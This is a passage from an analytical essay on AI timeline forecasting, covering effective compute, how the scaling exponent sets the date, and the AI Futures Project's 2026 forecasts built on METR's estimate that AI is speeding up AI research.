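Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending held up well by this test, but her assumption about algorithms could alone account for an error of 14 years. The last row is rough because it applies a recent rate to every year since 2020, and because the gain from a new method can depend on the scale at which it is measured.

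The same adjustment gives some idea of which yardstick was closest. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would be equivalent to one of 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations using 2020 methods if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> if it improved sixfold. If the Claude models of 2026 are close to transformative, the requirement is above the estimate based on one lifetime of learning and a little below the estimate for a brain-sized network trained on short examples. Cotra gave those two yardsticks a combined weight of 25%.

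### Effective compute

Forecasters now often allow for better algorithms by using effective compute instead of physical computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly increases of 1.5 times in hardware computation per dollar, 2.5 times in spending, and 3 times from better algorithms, then round the 11.25 down. Using the sixfold estimate for algorithms would give 22.5.

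Using effective compute fixes the biggest fault in forecasts from physical size, but it makes the claim behind them harder to test. A forecaster can count physical computation before knowing how capable a model is, whereas researchers estimate the algorithmic gain from how capable models turned out to be. If a new model does unexpectedly well for its size, they record a larger gain, and the model's capability again matches its effective compute. Past data therefore can't really contradict the claim that capability follows effective compute. The concept is useful for prediction only if algorithms keep improving at a similar rate, and no law of hardware guarantees that they will.

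### How the exponent sets the date

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute needs an exponent before it gives a date. If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, and capability grows as effective compute to the power a, the time needed for capability to grow by a factor of G is

years = log G / (a × log r)

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and human-level AI needs 100 times today's capability on some measure. The wait in years is then 2 divided by the exponent, so it is 2 years if the exponent is 1, 4 if it is 0.5, and 8 if it is 0.25. The table also shows the wait if compute grows fourfold a year, which is roughly what Genewein and colleagues expect if spending stops growing, or 22.5-fold, which uses the higher estimate for algorithms.

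| Exponent | 4-fold growth a year | 10-fold | 22.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 13.3 years | 8 years | 5.9 years |

Forecasters know the short-term growth rate to within a factor of two or three, but they barely know the exponent for general capability. The assumption that human-level AI requires 100 times today's capability is just as uncertain. If it required 10,000 times, every number in the table would double.

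A logarithmic relation makes the choice of measure even more important. If capability were the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have a capability of 26. A forecaster who used this scale would have to say how many more points human-level AI requires. At one point a year, gaining two points would take two years, while a hundredfold increase to 2,600 would take 2,574 years, though nobody thinks human-level AI is that high on the scale.

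### If a new architecture changes the exponent

Suppose the exponent is 0.25, so the wait is eight years at tenfold annual growth. After two years, capability has grown 3.2-fold, and someone introduces an architecture that performs equally well at that scale but has an exponent of 0.5. Capability still has to grow 32-fold, which takes three years at the new exponent, so the total wait falls from eight years to five.

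The new architecture might also start behind. If it were half as capable as the old one at the switch, it would need another 0.6 years to catch up. It would overtake the old architecture after about 1.2 years, but a developer who compared the two on the first day would probably reject it.

A forecaster might count such a change twice. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.25, a tenfold increase in computation improves the new architecture as much as a hundredfold increase improves the old one. A forecaster can record this as an exponent of 0.5 with tenfold growth in effective compute, or as the old exponent of 0.25 with hundredfold growth. Either is correct, but combining the new exponent with the hundredfold growth would make progress look twice as fast as it is.

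An improvement in the exponent is also very hard to predict from a smooth trend, because published estimates of algorithmic progress average over years in which most changes were small. One improvement in the exponent could make the next few years differ quite a lot from that average, and a long period without one could slow progress even if developers kept finding small improvements.

### Linear or exponential growth

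Genewein and colleagues don't choose an exponent, and say that exponential growth in effective compute might lead to anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. Growth would be linear if capability rose with the logarithm of effective compute, and exponential if it rose in proportion to effective compute.

But capability can grow exponentially without being proportional to compute. If compute grows tenfold a year and capability scales as compute to the power of 0.25, capability still grows 1.8-fold a year and doubles about every 14 months. So exponential growth in capability over time doesn't show that capability grows linearly or faster with size. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that performance on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years, and take it to suggest that capabilities grew faster than linearly over time. That growth is also compatible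 with sharply diminishing returns to computation.

They think effective compute could grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. If capability scales as compute raised to the power of 1, 0.5 or 0.25, it would then grow 1,000-fold, 32-fold or 5.6-fold. Depending on how capability is measured, 1,000-fold growth could mean a completely different world, and 5.6-fold growth might mean a much better research assistant.

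AI could also speed up the growth of effective compute by doing AI research. Genewein and colleagues say this could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as capability rises. In theory, such growth becomes infinite at a definite date, but they expect real-world limits to make it level off long before then. They leave open when those limits will take effect, and recommend tracking how much AI research AI systems do. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project go further and use this measure as their main evidence.

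### Forecasting from measured trends

The AI Futures Project is the group behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's forecasts have moved both ways since:

- In April 2025, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but their median dates were later.
- At the end of 2025 they lengthened their forecasts. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’* gives 2034 as their revised date for superintelligence.
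- Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In November 2026 they again pointed to 2027, now as the likely date for a superhuman AI researcher.

They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI.

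Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's earlier model was based partly on size. It extended METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method. They couldn't say which horizon would correspond to an automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed about how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows, and that alone could produce vastly different dates. The forecasters switched to using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

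*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies more on extending measured trends. Its main evidence is an investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

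Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making programming 1.7 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the research labour, research also needs computation for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs. If algorithms accounted for 70% of progress and everything else stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to be twice as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

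Lifland and colleagues then applied several methods to the date of a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
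| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability score | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. The forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and took the median date from them. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

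This approach is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the exponent that relates size to capability. The measured trend already includes the effect of size, along with the effects of new algorithms and of AI's own contribution. If the trend continues, the forecast works even though nobody can explain the trend.

### How far the trends can carry a forecast

The measurements are few and imprecise. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers anything from a modest acceleration to a dramatic one. If the true figure is 1.3 and 80% of the gain comes from AI, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.24. The public also can't check all the evidence on bottlenecks that could stop the trend, because Anthropic had METR's analysis of them redacted, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

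Small differences in acceleration also lead to very different dates. Suppose the goal requires as much progress as ten years would bring at the old pace, and progress is now twice that pace:

| What happens to the pace | Time to the goal |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |

Two measurements can't show whether a trend is linear or exponential. Lifland and colleagues also consider a speed-up from AI of 1.2 in May 2026, which would mean the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps growing by the same amount every six months, the speed-up will be 2.7 in November 2027, but if it keeps growing by the same factor, the speed-up will be 9.6. Choosing between the two requires a theory of how AI research works, so the approach relies on theory more than it seems to.

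METR's "twice as fast" refers to points on a capability index, which has no natural unit, and other measures give different answers. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), but Radar Digital reports that capability scores didn't accelerate to the same extent. (Cotra now works at METR.) Thezvi mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and connects this earlier acceleration with the rise of reasoning models. If a new training method caused that acceleration, another might have contributed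 to the latest one, and such a gain may not continue.

The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears because several of them share sources. Two rely directly on METR's estimate, and others rely on Anthropic's accounts of its own work. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. An error in these sources would move several of the dates together.

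Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The filtered model's February 2027 date therefore comes from a small set of unusual simulations. The model that produced them had just made a bad prediction, and they might match the new figure for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters required the simulations to match the lower speed-up in May as well, the predicted dates became later. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

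None of this shows that their dates are too early, since errors in noisy data can go either way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the update, thezvi agrees that forecasts should have become shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

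That assumption may already be failing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 凤凰网. Six weeks is much less than the uncertainty in any of these forecasts, but a long pause by several companies could change the date of human-level AI more than any error in the exponent would.
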